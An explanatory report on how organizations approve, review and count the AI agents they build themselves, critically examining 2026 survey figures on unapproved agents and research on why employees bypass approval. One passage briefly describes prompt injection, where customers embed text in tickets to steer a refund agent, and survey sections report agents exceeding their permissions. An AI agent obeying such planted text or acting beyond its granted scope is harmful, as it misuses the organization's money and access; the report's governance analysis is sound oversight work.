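# How organizations approve and roll out the AI agents they build themselves

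## What an internally built agent is, and what counts as approval

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out. An internally built agent is one that an organization makes or configures for its own use instead of buying it from a supplier. Engineers may write it from scratch, or someone in the finance department may fill in a form on a platform such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. Either way, the organization usually has rules about who must approve new software before it is used. An agent that runs without the required approval is a shadow agent. The name follows "shadow IT", the older term for technology that people in an organization use without the IT department's formal approval.

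It can be hard to tell whether an agent has been approved. People use "approval" for at least four different decisions, and agents tend to gain users and powers after one of those decisions is made.

### How an agent works

There is no agreed definition of an agent, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges. For practical purposes, *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on office computers, defines an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a browser, a file system or a command line.

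Suppose a retailer's support department wants an agent that reads customers' complaints, or tickets, and issues refunds. The program first sends the model a set of instructions, the text of one ticket and a list of the available tools, with the inputs each tool takes. The model replies in a format the program can parse, such as a request to look up order 4417. The program runs the lookup and sends the result back to the model, along with everything that came before. The model now has the price and the delivery date, and its next reply may be a request to refund $40. The program passes that request to the payment system and returns the confirmation to the model. The loop continues until the model replies that the ticket needs nothing more, or until the program reaches a limit on the number of steps.

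The model only produces text. It can affect the retailer's money only through a tool that runs with somebody's access rights, so a reviewer can limit the agent by restricting the tool, whatever text the model produces. IMDA recommends access controls that stop the agent from calling a tool over an instruction in the prompt not to use it, because the controls are more reliable.

Agents are harder to review than ordinary software because nobody fixes their sequence of actions in advance. The programmer Simon Willison's *Building effective agents* highlights a distinction that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI developer Anthropic draw between workflows, which follow predefined patterns, and agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A reviewer cannot tell from the refund agent's code which refunds it will make. And since customers write the tickets,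 a dishonest customer can include text meant to steer the model, an attack called prompt injection.

The word "agent" also covers simpler products. Microsoft uses it for "knowledge-only" assistants, which answer questions from a set of documents and change nothing. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, excludes from its scope systems that only retrieve documents for a model. An organization's count of its own agents can therefore depend heavily on which definition it uses.

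### Four kinds of in-house agent

The smallest kind is a personal script, which one employee writes and runs on their own computer. According to Canale and Soulis, a few dozen lines are enough. Because the script has no installer, an inventory of installed products will miss it.

Employees who do not program can configure an agent on a low-code or chat platform. In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, users fill in fields in a prompt template. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the features of deployed agents, found this approach across enterprise agent builders. These agents count as internally built, even though a supplier wrote the platform, because the organization decides what the agent is for and what it can access. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), such platforms let organizations obtain agents without in-house technical expertise but raise new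 questions about supplier risk.

A team service runs in production, which means people rely on it for daily work and a team maintains it. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes one at the Brazilian technology company Zup, a coding agent made up of a command-line program, a backend server and a central engine that coordinates the work. PwC Singapore has another, which uses three coordinated agents to draft the research sections of internal reports.

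A company-wide agent is open to staff in general. One example is Microsoft's Employee Self-Service Agent, which answers questions about IT support, human resources and facilities. *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, Microsoft's account of how its IT department governs agents that its own staff build, reports that this agent needed an additional review by European works councils, which represent employees, because it can access sensitive personal information.

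These kinds of agent differ in reach, but reach is only a rough guide to harm. A personal script that can issue payments may do more damage than a company-wide agent that looks up holiday rules. IMDA distinguishes two properties that matter more. One is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. The other is its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* finds that organizations use internal agents mainly where a person can review the output or a program can verify it, as with code or research. The refund agent, by contrast, pays people outside the company, and reviewing its output afterward does not bring the money back.

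### The refund agent, from prototype to production

A support employee starts with a prototype. They invent ten support tickets, paste them into a script or a low-code platform, and check whether the model proposes sensible refunds. The prototype uses no customer data and cannot move money. Someone could already review the choice of model and platform, because the supplier will receive whatever the employee later enters into the agent.

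Invented tickets soon stop being informative, so the employee connects the agent to the real ticket system. This takes a connector, a ready-made link between the agent and another system. Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets agents find and use outside tools and data. The agent also needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, to prove to the ticket system that the request comes from someone entitled to make it. The simplest one available is the employee's own login. The agent then has inherited permissions, meaning it can do what the person who started it can do. According to MCP's documentation, cited by Canale and Soulis, a server on the user's machine "runs with your user account permissions". The point just before the agent first reaches real tickets is a second opportunity for review, and the last before customers' details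 are exposed.

Next, the agent gets a tool for issuing refunds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates data tools, which retrieve information, from action tools, which change records or send messages. Until now the agent had only data tools, and the refund tool is an action tool. The owner of the payment system could review the change if they heard about it. But if the agent inherits the rights of a support employee who already issues refunds, it needs no new permission from anyone.

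Sharing an agent with colleagues changes what inherited permissions mean, because the person using the agent may not be the person who built it. According to Microsoft, the maker of a Copilot Studio agent can attach a tool using the maker's own credentials, and the agent will then use those credentials for every user. A trainee with no authority to issue refunds could then issue them through a supervisor's agent. Having each user sign in personally is safer, but by default makers can choose either option. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it was developing a check to prevent people from sharing or publishing agents that depend on a maker's credentials.

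IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This limit is clear for a personal script, but for a shared agent it is unclear about whose authority counts, since the supervisor in this example granted only rights the supervisor already had.

Sharing is therefore a natural point for review, and organizations set the threshold differently. Microsoft lets its employees publish a custom agent to up to ten people, even if the agent writes data, and requires its full set of reviews for agents bound for the company catalog. Microsoft's slide deck *Agent Lifecycle Management and Governance leveraging FastTrack* describes a stricter arrangement, in which makers cannot share personal agents and an IT administrator approves agents before publication.

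In production, the refund agent starts by itself whenever a ticket arrives, with no user present to sign in. Microsoft warns that if an administrator blocks makers' credentials in Copilot Studio, agents that run on a schedule or in the background will fail. The retailer must either leave the supervisor's stored login in place or give the agent its own identity. IMDA favors a unique identity for each agent, tied to a responsible person or department and issued from a central system. Whoever runs that system learns of the agent when the team requests an identity, and can stop it then. Someone can also stop it when the software is released to production. After that, the remaining checks are reviews of individual refunds and a new review of the agent when the team changes its model, instructions or tools.

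### Four things called approval

In the course of this history several people may have said yes to the refund agent, each to something different.

| What someone approves | The refund agent's case | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | The IT department lets staff use a low-code platform | What they build on it |
| This agent and its use | The head of support and a security reviewer accept an agent that pays refunds of up to $50 | Whether its credentials allow more than that |
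| Its access | The payments team issues an account that can make refunds but cannot change bank details | Whether refunds are a suitable job for an agent |
| A single action | A supervisor confirms one refund of $400 | Whether the agent should be running at all |

Approving a tool for building agents is the broadest form of approval and decides the least about any particular agent. Microsoft lets employees in every role use its simpler agent builders and reserves the most powerful ones for developers, which limits how powerful an agent most staff can build. PwC Singapore, in the account IMDA published, divides the narrower decisions among several people. A use case owner confirms that the report-drafting agent serves a legitimate need, a technology risk team advises on access rights and data sources, and the staff who use the drafts check them before relying on them.

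Access is hard to approve well because the approver has to predict what the agent will need. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its task requires. Booth and colleagues list applying this principle to an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed" as an open question. The refund agent's needs are fairly easy to predict because its task is narrow. An agent whose job is "helping the support team" has no obvious boundary, so its builder will be tempted to request access to everything.

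Run-time approval is the form that users see most often, and it is easy to mistake for the others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that agents created in HubSpot's Breeze need a person's approval for their actions by default, but agents with automatic triggers can run in the background without it. It also matters who approves. At Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore, an internal IT agent proposes fixes for password resets and other easily reversed jobs, and the employee who asked for help confirms them. This works for a password reset, but letting customers confirm their own refunds would provide no check. Even a well-chosen approver gets tired, and IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, because a very low rate may mean that they are approving without looking.

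The refund agent could therefore run on a permitted platform, use a login that its maker legitimately holds, and have a colleague click "approve" on each payment, without anyone responsible having considered whether the company wants such an agent. Everyone involved could still honestly say that it had been approved. From here on, "review" means this missing decision about the particular agent, its use and the access it needs.

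### Prior and retroactive review

A prior review finishes before the agent touches live data or systems, and the reviewer can refuse the agent or change it. A retroactive review begins after the agent is in real use. A review that starts before launch but ends afterward does not count as prior, and neither does a form that an official has to sign and cannot decline.

Real use of the refund agent begins when it processes its first real ticket, even if that happens before the production release. A pilot on real customers' complaints counts, even if only one employee sees the results. Running the agent on exported old tickets counts too, because this also sends customers' details to the model's supplier.

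By the company's own account, Dayos's IT agent meets the standard for approval. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The scores determined what the agent may do. It resolves about 60% of tickets without an engineer, needs an engineer's sign-off to act on another 30%, and does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of software to production. The exclusion of those tickets is the best evidence that the assessment could affect what Dayos approved.

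Microsoft's internal rules give a more mixed result, partly by design. Microsoft doesn't review knowledge-only agents and relies instead on requests to take them down, because it considers them low-risk and existing document controls limit what they can reveal. Agents in the company catalog must pass reviews of security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI before publication. Those reviews come before the catalog release, but they may be retroactive if the starting point is the first day ten colleagues used the agent on real work. Microsoft also registers new professionally developed agents and expects them to meet its policies within 14 days. It says it aims for them to comply from the start, but if an agent handled live data during those two weeks, a check completed on the last day would be too late to count as prior review.

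Review can also come too early, when there is little to examine. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes companies in which a team must wait for permission from a review board or security function before it writes any code. The board has full power to refuse, but it can judge only a proposal. If the support department had asked to build "an assistant that summarizes tickets" and added the refund tool two months later, the board's approval would not cover the agent with that tool. A prior review has to cover the tools and access the agent will have when it first serves a real customer, and a new power such as issuing refunds needs a new review before anyone switches it on.

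## How many agents run without approval: the survey evidence

In several surveys published in 2026, more than half of organizations reported AI agents that their IT or security staff had not known about or had not approved. None of these surveys counted the agents that began real work before a review, so such agents could be a few percent of all agents in use or the majority.

### The survey for Token Security

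The highest figure comes from a Cloud Security Alliance press release, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). Of the respondents, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident in their visibility into agents. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. The Alliance, a not-for-profit association of security practitioners and companies, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling AI agents, paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire.

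The wording behind the 82% is broad. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance blog post, describes these organizations as having discovered at least one agent or workflow "that security or IT did not previously know about". A "workflow" can include ordinary automation in which no model chooses the actions. The answer also covers a whole year, so a retailer whose IT department found an unregistered refund agent in March and shut it down the same day would still be in the 82% the following January. The title of the press release is misleading because an agent that someone has discovered is no longer unknown.

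The answers behind the 82% and the 68% can both be true of the same organization, although the Alliance treats them as a mismatch between perception and reality. At least half of the respondents must have given both, since the two shares add up to 150%. A security team that searches for agents every week will find some it did not know about and may have good reason to feel confident about the rest, while a team that never searches will find none. The discovery rate therefore depends on how hard organizations look as well as on how many agents run unnoticed.

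Respondents mostly found the agents in places where staff build things for themselves. Internal automation or scripting environments were the most common, at 51%, followed by language-model platforms, including custom tools, assistants and plugins, at 47%. Developers' own workflows and online business software with built-in automation were each at 40%. The business software category fits in-house building less well, because an agent can appear there when someone switches on a feature in a product the organization already bought.

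The survey also covered how organizations control agents while they run. At 53% of organizations, agents act alone on low-risk tasks and a person reviews higher-risk actions. Another 24% involve a person in most tasks, and 13% let agents run fully autonomously. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% require a person to approve the action, 24% require a log entry, and 11% block the action automatically. These rules govern single actions, not the decision to run an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that a security team cannot decide when an agent needs human approval if it doesn't know the agent exists.

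In the same survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% of respondents said they clearly document what their agents are for, and 68% said they review permissions. These steps are closer to a review of the agent itself, but either could happen after launch, and neither can cover an agent that the organization has not found. Practice is weakest at the end of an agent's life, with only 19% highly confident that they fully retire their agents. An abandoned refund agent, for example, may still have a login that can move money.

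### Unsanctioned agents and missing policies

The Cloud Security Alliance ran a similar survey for Zenity, another vendor of agent security software, which also funded the work and helped write the questions. It collected 445 responses in September and November 2025. In the resulting report, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 54% of organizations report between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. "Unsanctioned" is closer to "unapproved" than "unknown" is, but the range is so wide that it groups a company with one unsanctioned script with a company that has 90 agents able to change customer records. The other 46% may have none, have more than 100, or not know how many they have.

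Only 31% of the organizations had formally adopted a policy on agents. Where there is no policy, respondents have to decide what "unsanctioned" means. If an employee builds an agent with a permitted tool and breaks no written rule, one company might count the agent as sanctioned and another might not. Strictly speaking, an agent cannot be a shadow agent at a company with no rule that covers agents, even if no one has reviewed it.

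Even a diligent respondent would have trouble counting their organization's agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that 43% of organizations use four or more platforms for agents and only 5% use a single one, so a complete count means combining lists from several platforms. Only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

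*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) presents a third Alliance survey, with 228 responses from January 2026. The survey's sponsor, Aembit, sells access management for agents and helped write the questionnaire. Of the respondents, 63% agreed that different teams describe AI agents inconsistently. At 31% of organizations, agents operate under a human user's identity, and only 32% of respondents could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. An agent that uses an employee's login can be hard to count because the logs may show only the employee.

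Baron also reports that 18% of organizations used no agents. If the same share of respondents to the survey for Token Security, carried out in the same month, had no agents, every remaining organization would need to have found an unknown one to reach that survey's 82%, which is hard to believe. More likely, the Token survey drew organizations that already used agents, or its phrase "agent or workflow" led people to count more things.

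### Access and review in the EMA survey

In a survey published in August 2026, the research and consulting firm Enterprise Management Associates questioned 202 IT and security decision-makers for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. The respondents worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. According to the technology news site TechInformed, 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents did not have more access than needed, but only 33% said that new agents received just the access their task required.

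The 33% are respondents who chose the strictest answer when EMA asked how their organizations give agents access. They were describing a practice, and EMA did not test whether the organizations had checked the permissions their agents actually held. Others have described the figure more strongly. The headline of Cequence Security's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned* goes on to claim that only 33% "actually enforce" this, and SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) contrasts what organizations believe with what they have verified.

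According to SecureWorld, another 38% of organizations give agents broad standing access and review it periodically, and about 8% rarely or never review it. Almost 11% give an agent the full permissions of whoever deployed it, and almost 9% have no consistent process. These answers contrast with the 94% who said they were confident, but less than it first appears, because nearly half of that group chose "somewhat confident". Someone whose company reviews broad access every few months could honestly give that answer.

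EMA also found that a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment at 67.8% of organizations. EMA takes this as a sign that governance arrives late and causes friction, but it is at least as good evidence that many reviewers can refuse an agent, as they must be able to for prior review to work. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* describes a similar result from AvePoint, a data-management software vendor, which found that 86% of organizations had delayed agent deployments over data security and governance concerns. Neither figure shows how many agents bypassed review, or whether the delayed agents had already handled live data in a pilot.

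The chief information or technology officer gives final approval for production deployments at 54.5% of the organizations EMA surveyed, and the head of security does at 15.8%. Approval from outside the security department need not be a weakness, as long as the approver has heard from someone who examined the agent.

EMA concluded that 47% of respondents cannot reliably list all their agents. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, 53% have an automated central inventory of agents, 18% keep one by hand, and 28% have only partial visibility. EMA's figure therefore treats every manual inventory as unreliable, although a spreadsheet may be complete for a company with eight agents.

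### Surveys that asked about approval or governance

*Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), from the US arm of the accounting and consulting firm EY, gives the most direct figure on approval. EY commissioned an online poll of 500 US business leaders at technology companies with 5,000 or more employees, conducted from January 30 to February 17, 2026. They reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives operated without formal approval or oversight. An "initiative" could be a chatbot trial or a purchased product, and one may have approval but no oversight, or the reverse. A director at a company of that size can also only guess at what other departments are doing.

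EY's questions about priorities and authority may be more reliable, because executives know these things firsthand. Most companies (85%) prioritized speed to market and dealing with risks along the way, while 15% prioritized exhaustive vetting before launch. Half of the executives said that their AI governance or ethics leaders could halt a high-priority project on their own authority. Another 42% said that only the board or chief executive could do so. At those companies, even a thorough, early review of an important project by a governance leader might not count as prior review unless the board or chief executive took part.

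For *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), by the identity and access software company Okta, the research firm Apprize360 surveyed 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries in March 2026. Apprize360 asked the workers whether they had ever used AI tools in their jobs "WITHOUT explicit approval from your IT or security team". 52% said they had, ranging from 31% in France to 67% in the United States, and 24% did so regularly. Among the executives, 90% were confident in their organization's visibility into AI tools.

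Every worker in Okta's sample had used AI in the previous three months, so the share among all employees is probably lower. The question also covers far more than agents built in-house, since an employee who once pasted an email into a personal chatbot account should answer yes. When Okta asked workers who used unapproved tools why they did so, 80% said using their own accounts was easier, 78% said their team already used the tool and considered it normal, and 57% said approval was too slow or difficult. Only 6% said they had not known they needed approval.

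Deloitte, another consulting firm, published a survey in January 2026 that asked 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries about agent governance in general. All were directly involved in their organizations' AI programs, and 21% said they had a mature governance model for AI agents. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and audit trails of agents' actions. All three control agents in operation, so a company could review every agent before launch and still fall among the other 79% because it lacks real-time monitoring.

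Two surveys from autumn 2026 add limited evidence. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 62% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. This is one of the few survey questions about whether deployment came before safeguards, but it covers AI tools in general and lets respondents decide which safeguards are "right". About a quarter of respondents had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), 87% of 3,600 decision-makers pointed to a gap in approval and control. That is an opinion about the need for improvement, which respondents could hold whether their company had one unreviewed agent or hundreds.

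### Sponsors, samples and wording

Token Security, Zenity, Aembit, Cequence and Okta all sell products for the problem their surveys describe. That does not make the answers false, but it influences which questions the companies ask and how they present the results. In the Cloud Security Alliance release, Zenity's chief executive says that permission violations by agents are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently because only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their permissions. But 53% said it happened occasionally or sometimes.

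Figures can also change as people repeat them. Security Boulevard's *Security Gap Widens as Organizations Rush to Deploy AI Agents* (2025) reported an earlier EMA study's finding that 79% of organizations without written policies on agents had deployed them. EMA's own page for the study, *Agentic AI Identities*, states instead that 79% of all organizations deploy agents without written policies. If half of all organizations had no policy, the original finding would mean that about 40% of all organizations had deployed agents without one, not 79%.

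Another distortion comes from asking one group about another's behavior. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reports that 29% of employees have turned to unsanctioned AI agents for work, citing a summer 2025 survey of data security professionals. According to Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), the survey's 1,725 respondents were security chiefs and other senior decision-makers at companies with at least 500 employees. Their estimates are weak evidence about behavior that employees may be hiding from them.

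The samples are not random either. The Cloud Security Alliance's web invitation, *The Age of Autonomous Action*, covers the same topics as the survey for Token Security and was probably its recruitment page. It offered a draw for 50 $10 gift cards and a pair of AirPods, and described the survey as about 29 questions taking five minutes, or roughly ten seconds per question. Rempe (2025), in *Cloud Security and AI Trends Survey*, recruited for a different Alliance survey through an online forum post, also with prizes. Someone who has just discovered an unknown agent has more reason to respond than someone who has never thought about the matter. If the sample of 418 were random, the margin of error on the 82% figure would be about four percentage points, but there is no formula for the error when respondents select themselves.

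A survey about unknown agents can also overcount or undercount unapproved ones. If company rules let the head of support approve low-value automation, a refund agent can have every approval it needs without the IT department knowing about it, and the survey would count that agent. The survey would miss an agent that the security team may have watched in its logs for months but that nobody has reviewed.

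Some of these errors make the problem look smaller. IT staff cannot report agents they have not found, and some will be reluctant to admit to the ones they have. An answer of "none" can therefore mean that nobody has looked. The same is true of interviews, such as those by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, whose participants reported no shadow agents. Since some errors raise the figure, others lower it, and nobody has measured their size, there is no sound way to adjust the 82%.

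### From organizations to agents

The security vendor Reco analyzed usage records from large enterprises, rather than questionnaire responses, and found that 80% of AI tools operated without IT oversight (Muncaster, 2026, *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*). This figure is a percentage of tools, not of organizations or people.

| Figure | Percentage of what | What it measures |
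|---|---|---|
| 82%, Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | Organizations | Found at least one unknown agent or workflow within a year |
| 54%, Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | Organizations | Report 1 to 100 unsanctioned agents |
| 52%, EY | Department-level AI initiatives, as executives see them | Run without formal approval or oversight |
| 52%, Okta | Knowledge workers who use AI | Have ever used an AI tool without explicit approval |
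| 80%, Muncaster on Reco's data | AI tools | Operate without IT oversight |

None of these figures is the percentage of internally built agents that run without approval. The figures for organizations are especially easy to misread, because an organization with many agents is counted even if only one of them runs without approval.

Suppose that every organization runs 40 agents and that each agent has a 4.2% chance of being unknown, independently of the others. Each agent then has a 95.8% chance of being known, and the chance that all 40 are known is 0.958⁴⁰, or about 18%. About 82% of organizations would therefore have at least one unknown agent, which matches the Alliance's headline figure even though fewer than one agent in 20 is unknown.

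The result depends on the number of agents. According to SecureWorld, more than 43% of organizations in the EMA survey ran between 6 and 20 agents, and nearly 40% ran more than 20. If every organization had 10 agents, each agent would need a 15.8% chance of being unknown to produce the same 82%. With 100 agents per organization, a 1.7% chance would be enough.

Independence is the less realistic assumption, because unregistered agents probably cluster. One team may build a dozen while the rest of the company builds none. Without independence, we can infer very little from the 82% about the share of agents that are unknown. If each affected organization had exactly one unknown agent among its 40, about 2% of all agents would be unknown. If all 40 were unknown, the share would be 82%. We also can't work out the share from the 41% of respondents who made more than one discovery, since a single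 search can turn up several agents.

The same arithmetic affects comparisons over time. If each agent's chance of being unknown stays at 4.2% while the typical organization grows from 10 agents to 40, the share of organizations with at least one unknown agent rises from 35% to 82%. A survey repeated in 2027 could therefore show a sharp deterioration even if companies had only built more agents.

### What better data would record

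A better study would count the agents in a random sample of organizations, using one definition of an agent throughout. For each agent, researchers would record when it first touched live data or systems and when someone able to refuse it finished a review. Comparing the two dates would show whether the review came before or after that first use, which no figure in these surveys can establish. The researchers would also record which approvals the organization's rules required at the time, to distinguish agents deployed in breach of a rule from agents that no rule covered.

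Usage records could help show how many agents run without approval. Microsoft counts an agent as active if it is in production and, in the past 28 days, has interacted with a user or run on its own at least once. By that measure, over 80% of the Fortune 500 had active agents built with its low-code tools in November 2025. The definition is clear enough for others to repeat the count. But a platform's records cover only the agents on that platform, and they do not show whether anyone approved an agent, so researchers would have to match them to the organization's review records.

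Surveys would also need to record each agent's tools, its permissions and the identity it runs under. If an organization has ten unreviewed agents that summarize meeting notes and one that issues refunds, a simple count gives eleven, but the refund agent may account for most of the possible harm. Results for each level of access would show whether reviewers are missing the agents that could do the most harm.

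Finally, the study would have to estimate how many agents the search missed. It could use the method biologists usually use to count animals, which is to search twice in different ways and compare the results. Suppose a check of issued credentials finds 30 agents, a scan of office computers finds 20, and 15 agents appear in both. The credential check found 15 of the scan's 20 agents, or three quarters. If it also found three quarters of all agents, the total is about 40. The two searches found 35 different agents, so about five remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but both would miss an agent that runs on an employee's own laptop under a personal account, so the true number is probably higher.

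## Why employees build and run agents without asking

Employees who bypass approval are usually trying to get their work done. Researchers have reported this about shadow IT for years and about chatbots more recently. They repeatedly name the same causes: official systems don't meet a need, IT departments respond slowly, and alternatives are available immediately. Little of this research covers agents, so applying it to them requires some inference.

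### Unmet needs, slow IT and easy access

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) gives the broadest overview. It reviews 107 scholarly works published since 2000 and counts how many discuss each cause. A poor fit between the IT department and the rest of the business and shortcomings in the official systems were discussed most often, in 41% of the works each. Poor fit includes IT staff not understanding the work or demanding extensive documentation for a small pilot, while users find the official systems complex, inflexible or broken. Employees' own motivation and the example of their peers appeared in 30% of the works. Slow IT departments and easier access to technology appeared in 21% each.

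These percentages measure how often researchers discussed a cause, not how much shadow IT it produces. About half of the works relied on case interviews, and people explaining why they broke a rule have reason to blame the IT department. Klotz and colleagues also cite a study that complicates the main explanation, in which users of a shadow system rated the mandatory system just as useful as non-users did. If the same holds for agents, a better official tool alone will not stop employees from building their own.

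In *Shadow IT*, Silic and Back (2014) examined a database of shadow software in organizations and found that the most used kinds were content apps, utility tools and "greynet" programs, which users install themselves and which get around network controls. Employees seem to have installed most of these for routine work, although a list of software doesn't show why anyone installed it.

Haag and Eckhardt (2017), in *Shadow IT*, separate personal causes of shadow IT, such as technical skill and creativity, from situational ones, such as the limits of official tools. They also point out that employees may use shadow IT even when they have no obstacle to get around. An employee may use WhatsApp at work simply because colleagues persuaded them to join the team's chat. Agents can spread the same way when someone on the support team shares a useful one.

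Employees need less technical skill to build their own tools than they used to. Klotz and colleagues already listed low-code platforms among the things that let departments build their own systems, and language models have made building easier still. Ray Canzanese of the security company Netskope told the technology news site Verdict that AI platforms are the fastest-growing category of shadow AI because people can easily create their own tools on them. Netskope found that employees at 5.5% of organizations were running agents built with programming frameworks such as LangChain.

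Mark Hoffman, who leads a research unit at the software company Asana, told Verdict that many engineers expect a request for permission to draw attention and get their approach shut down, so they "default to asking forgiveness, rather than permission". This is one observer's impression, but it suggests that builders may avoid review because they expect a refusal, not only because they find IT slow.

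*Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a review of 67 studies, describes how the reasons for using shadow IT shifted from convenience to keeping the business running during the pandemic, and then to improving how the organization works. An agent that handles refunds fits the last reason, and its builder may reasonably see it as an improvement the company should welcome.

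### The compliance budget

Even reasonable paperwork competes with everything else employees are asked to do. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The most important factor was the personal burdens and benefits of complying, both those employees had experienced and those they expected. Beautement and colleagues argue that people will put only so much effort into security before their compliance declines, and they call that amount of effort the "compliance budget".

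On this account, the same person may respond differently to the same form at different times. A support employee may fill in an agent registration without complaint after a quiet month, but may complain about it or skip it after a round of mandatory training, two password changes and a week's wait for access to a shared folder.

Employees will tolerate only so much security work, so Beautement and colleagues recommend asking for it where compliance matters most. If a company requires a full security assessment for an agent that summarizes meeting notes, the employee who built it will be less willing to go through another for an agent that issues refunds. A light process for low-risk agents can therefore improve compliance for the risky ones too.

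Seventeen interviews can show that some people reason this way, but not how many do or what their limits are. *Comply or die is dead*, a larger interview study, examined the reasons 126 employees gave for not complying with policy and also identified a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

### How employees justify breaking a rule

An employee can agree with a rule in general and still break it. In 1957 the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed that offenders excuse an act to themselves before committing it, which spares them the guilt that would otherwise hold them back. They called these excuses techniques of neutralization.

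*Neutralization* (Siponen and Vance, 2010) applied the idea to information security. Respondents read short stories about employees who break a security policy and estimated how likely they were to do the same. In one story, a manager copies a customer database, including credit card numbers, onto a USB drive to work while traveling. His company forbids this and has recently reprimanded someone for it, but he expects to save the company time and money. Respondents also rated their agreement with statements expressing six justifications.

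| Justification | It is acceptable to break the policy, or less wrong, because... | Correlation with intention to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to higher loyalties | It gets the job done | 0.66 |
| Defense of necessity | The deadline is tight or there is little choice | 0.57 |
| Metaphor of the ledger | Hard work and general compliance make up for it | 0.55 |
| Denial of injury | Nobody gets hurt | 0.53 |
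| Condemnation of the condemners | The policy is unreasonable, too restrictive or too slow to follow | 0.45 |
| Denial of responsibility | The policy is unclear or nobody publicized it | 0.34 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that agreement with the excuse and intention to break the rule rise together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Intention had a correlation of only −0.28 with expected formal punishment and −0.30 with the loss of colleagues' or managers' respect. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Intention shared about 44% of its variation with higher loyalties and 8% with formal punishment.

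Someone building the refund agent could use almost every excuse in the table. Customers are waiting for their money, the agent makes few mistakes, and the policy on "new software" may not mention agents. A slow review takes up the builder's time and also makes the rule easier to dismiss, since one of the excuses in the survey is that a policy "requires too much time to comply with".

The correlations probably overstate how much excuses lead people to break policy. The same questionnaire measured both the excuses and the intention, and someone who agrees that it is all right to break a policy to get a job done has nearly said they would break one. The respondents were also predicting their own behavior in fictional situations.

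In *A new perspective on neutralization and deterrence*, Silic, Barlow and Back (2017) surveyed employees at four organizations and found that the "metaphor of the ledger", the belief that past good behavior makes up for a violation, predicted both the intention to use shadow IT and its actual use. However, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland (Vestman, 2020) supports the claim that employees do not necessarily use such neutralization techniques to justify their violations.

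Clear rules might make it harder for employees to justify breaking them. *Justifying Shadow IT Usage* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2015) describes a planned laboratory experiment, not yet run, to test whether explicitly prohibiting a system makes people rely less on excuses for using it. The paper predicts that it will. It also describes earlier research in which messages aimed at employees' excuses worked as well as reminders of punishment. For agents, this favors a rule such as "any agent that can move money needs review" over a general policy on new technology.

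### The CSIRO interviews

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), a CSIRO study, gives a more recent account of why people use AI without approval. The researchers interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian operators of critical infrastructure between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten of the organizations were in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered what participants knew or suspected about informal AI use, the risks they saw in it and how their organizations controlled it.

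Participants at 26 of the 27 organizations described shadow AI as common. One estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it. Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft and summarize documents, look up regulations or get help with code. The one organization that reported none had blocked unapproved AI tools early. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues group the causes into seven drivers:

- *Productivity.* AI saved time on routine writing and research, and some organizations tolerated unapproved tools until they could offer an official one.
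- *Easy access.* Public tools cost little or nothing and were already on people's phones.
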